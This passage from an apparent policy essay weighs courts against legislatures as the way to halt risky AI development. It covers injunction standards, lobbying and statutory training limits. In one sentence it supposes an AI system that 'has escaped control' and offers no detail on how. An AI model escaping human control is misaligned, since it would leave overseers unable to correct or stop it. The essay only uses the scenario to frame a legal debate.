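Courts ask for imminent harm and reliable proof, but advocates of slowing AI argue that people must act before either exists. If plaintiffs sue before a system is built, their claim is speculative, but if they wait until it has escaped control, they may be too late. A serious but survivable accident might give them the evidence in time, but they can't count on one happening.

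Legislatures don't have to wait for that evidence. They can require precautions against a 1% risk, apply them to every developer and change them later. They can also weigh the interests of patients who need new treatments and might have no part in a lawsuit. If any of several hundred federal trial judges could halt a national industry over a disputed forecast, opponents of AI would look for the most sympathetic judge. Kaufmyn herself has begun to lobby San Francisco's city supervisors, saying "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

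But legislators can ignore a danger for years, especially when the companies responsible spend heavily on politics. A judge has to rule on any case properly brought, and can order a company to hand over its internal test results. Johnson argues that courts should not abandon people who may be in danger just because of difficult science and strong political pressure.

Legislatures are better placed than courts to decide on a general halt, because the decision requires choosing how much risk and delay to accept. Courts could then enforce that choice. Johnson points out that an injunction would have been easy to obtain if the collider had broken a binding safety standard. If Congress prohibited training above a set level without approved safeguards, a judge would not have to estimate the chance of extinction to stop a developer that broke the rule.
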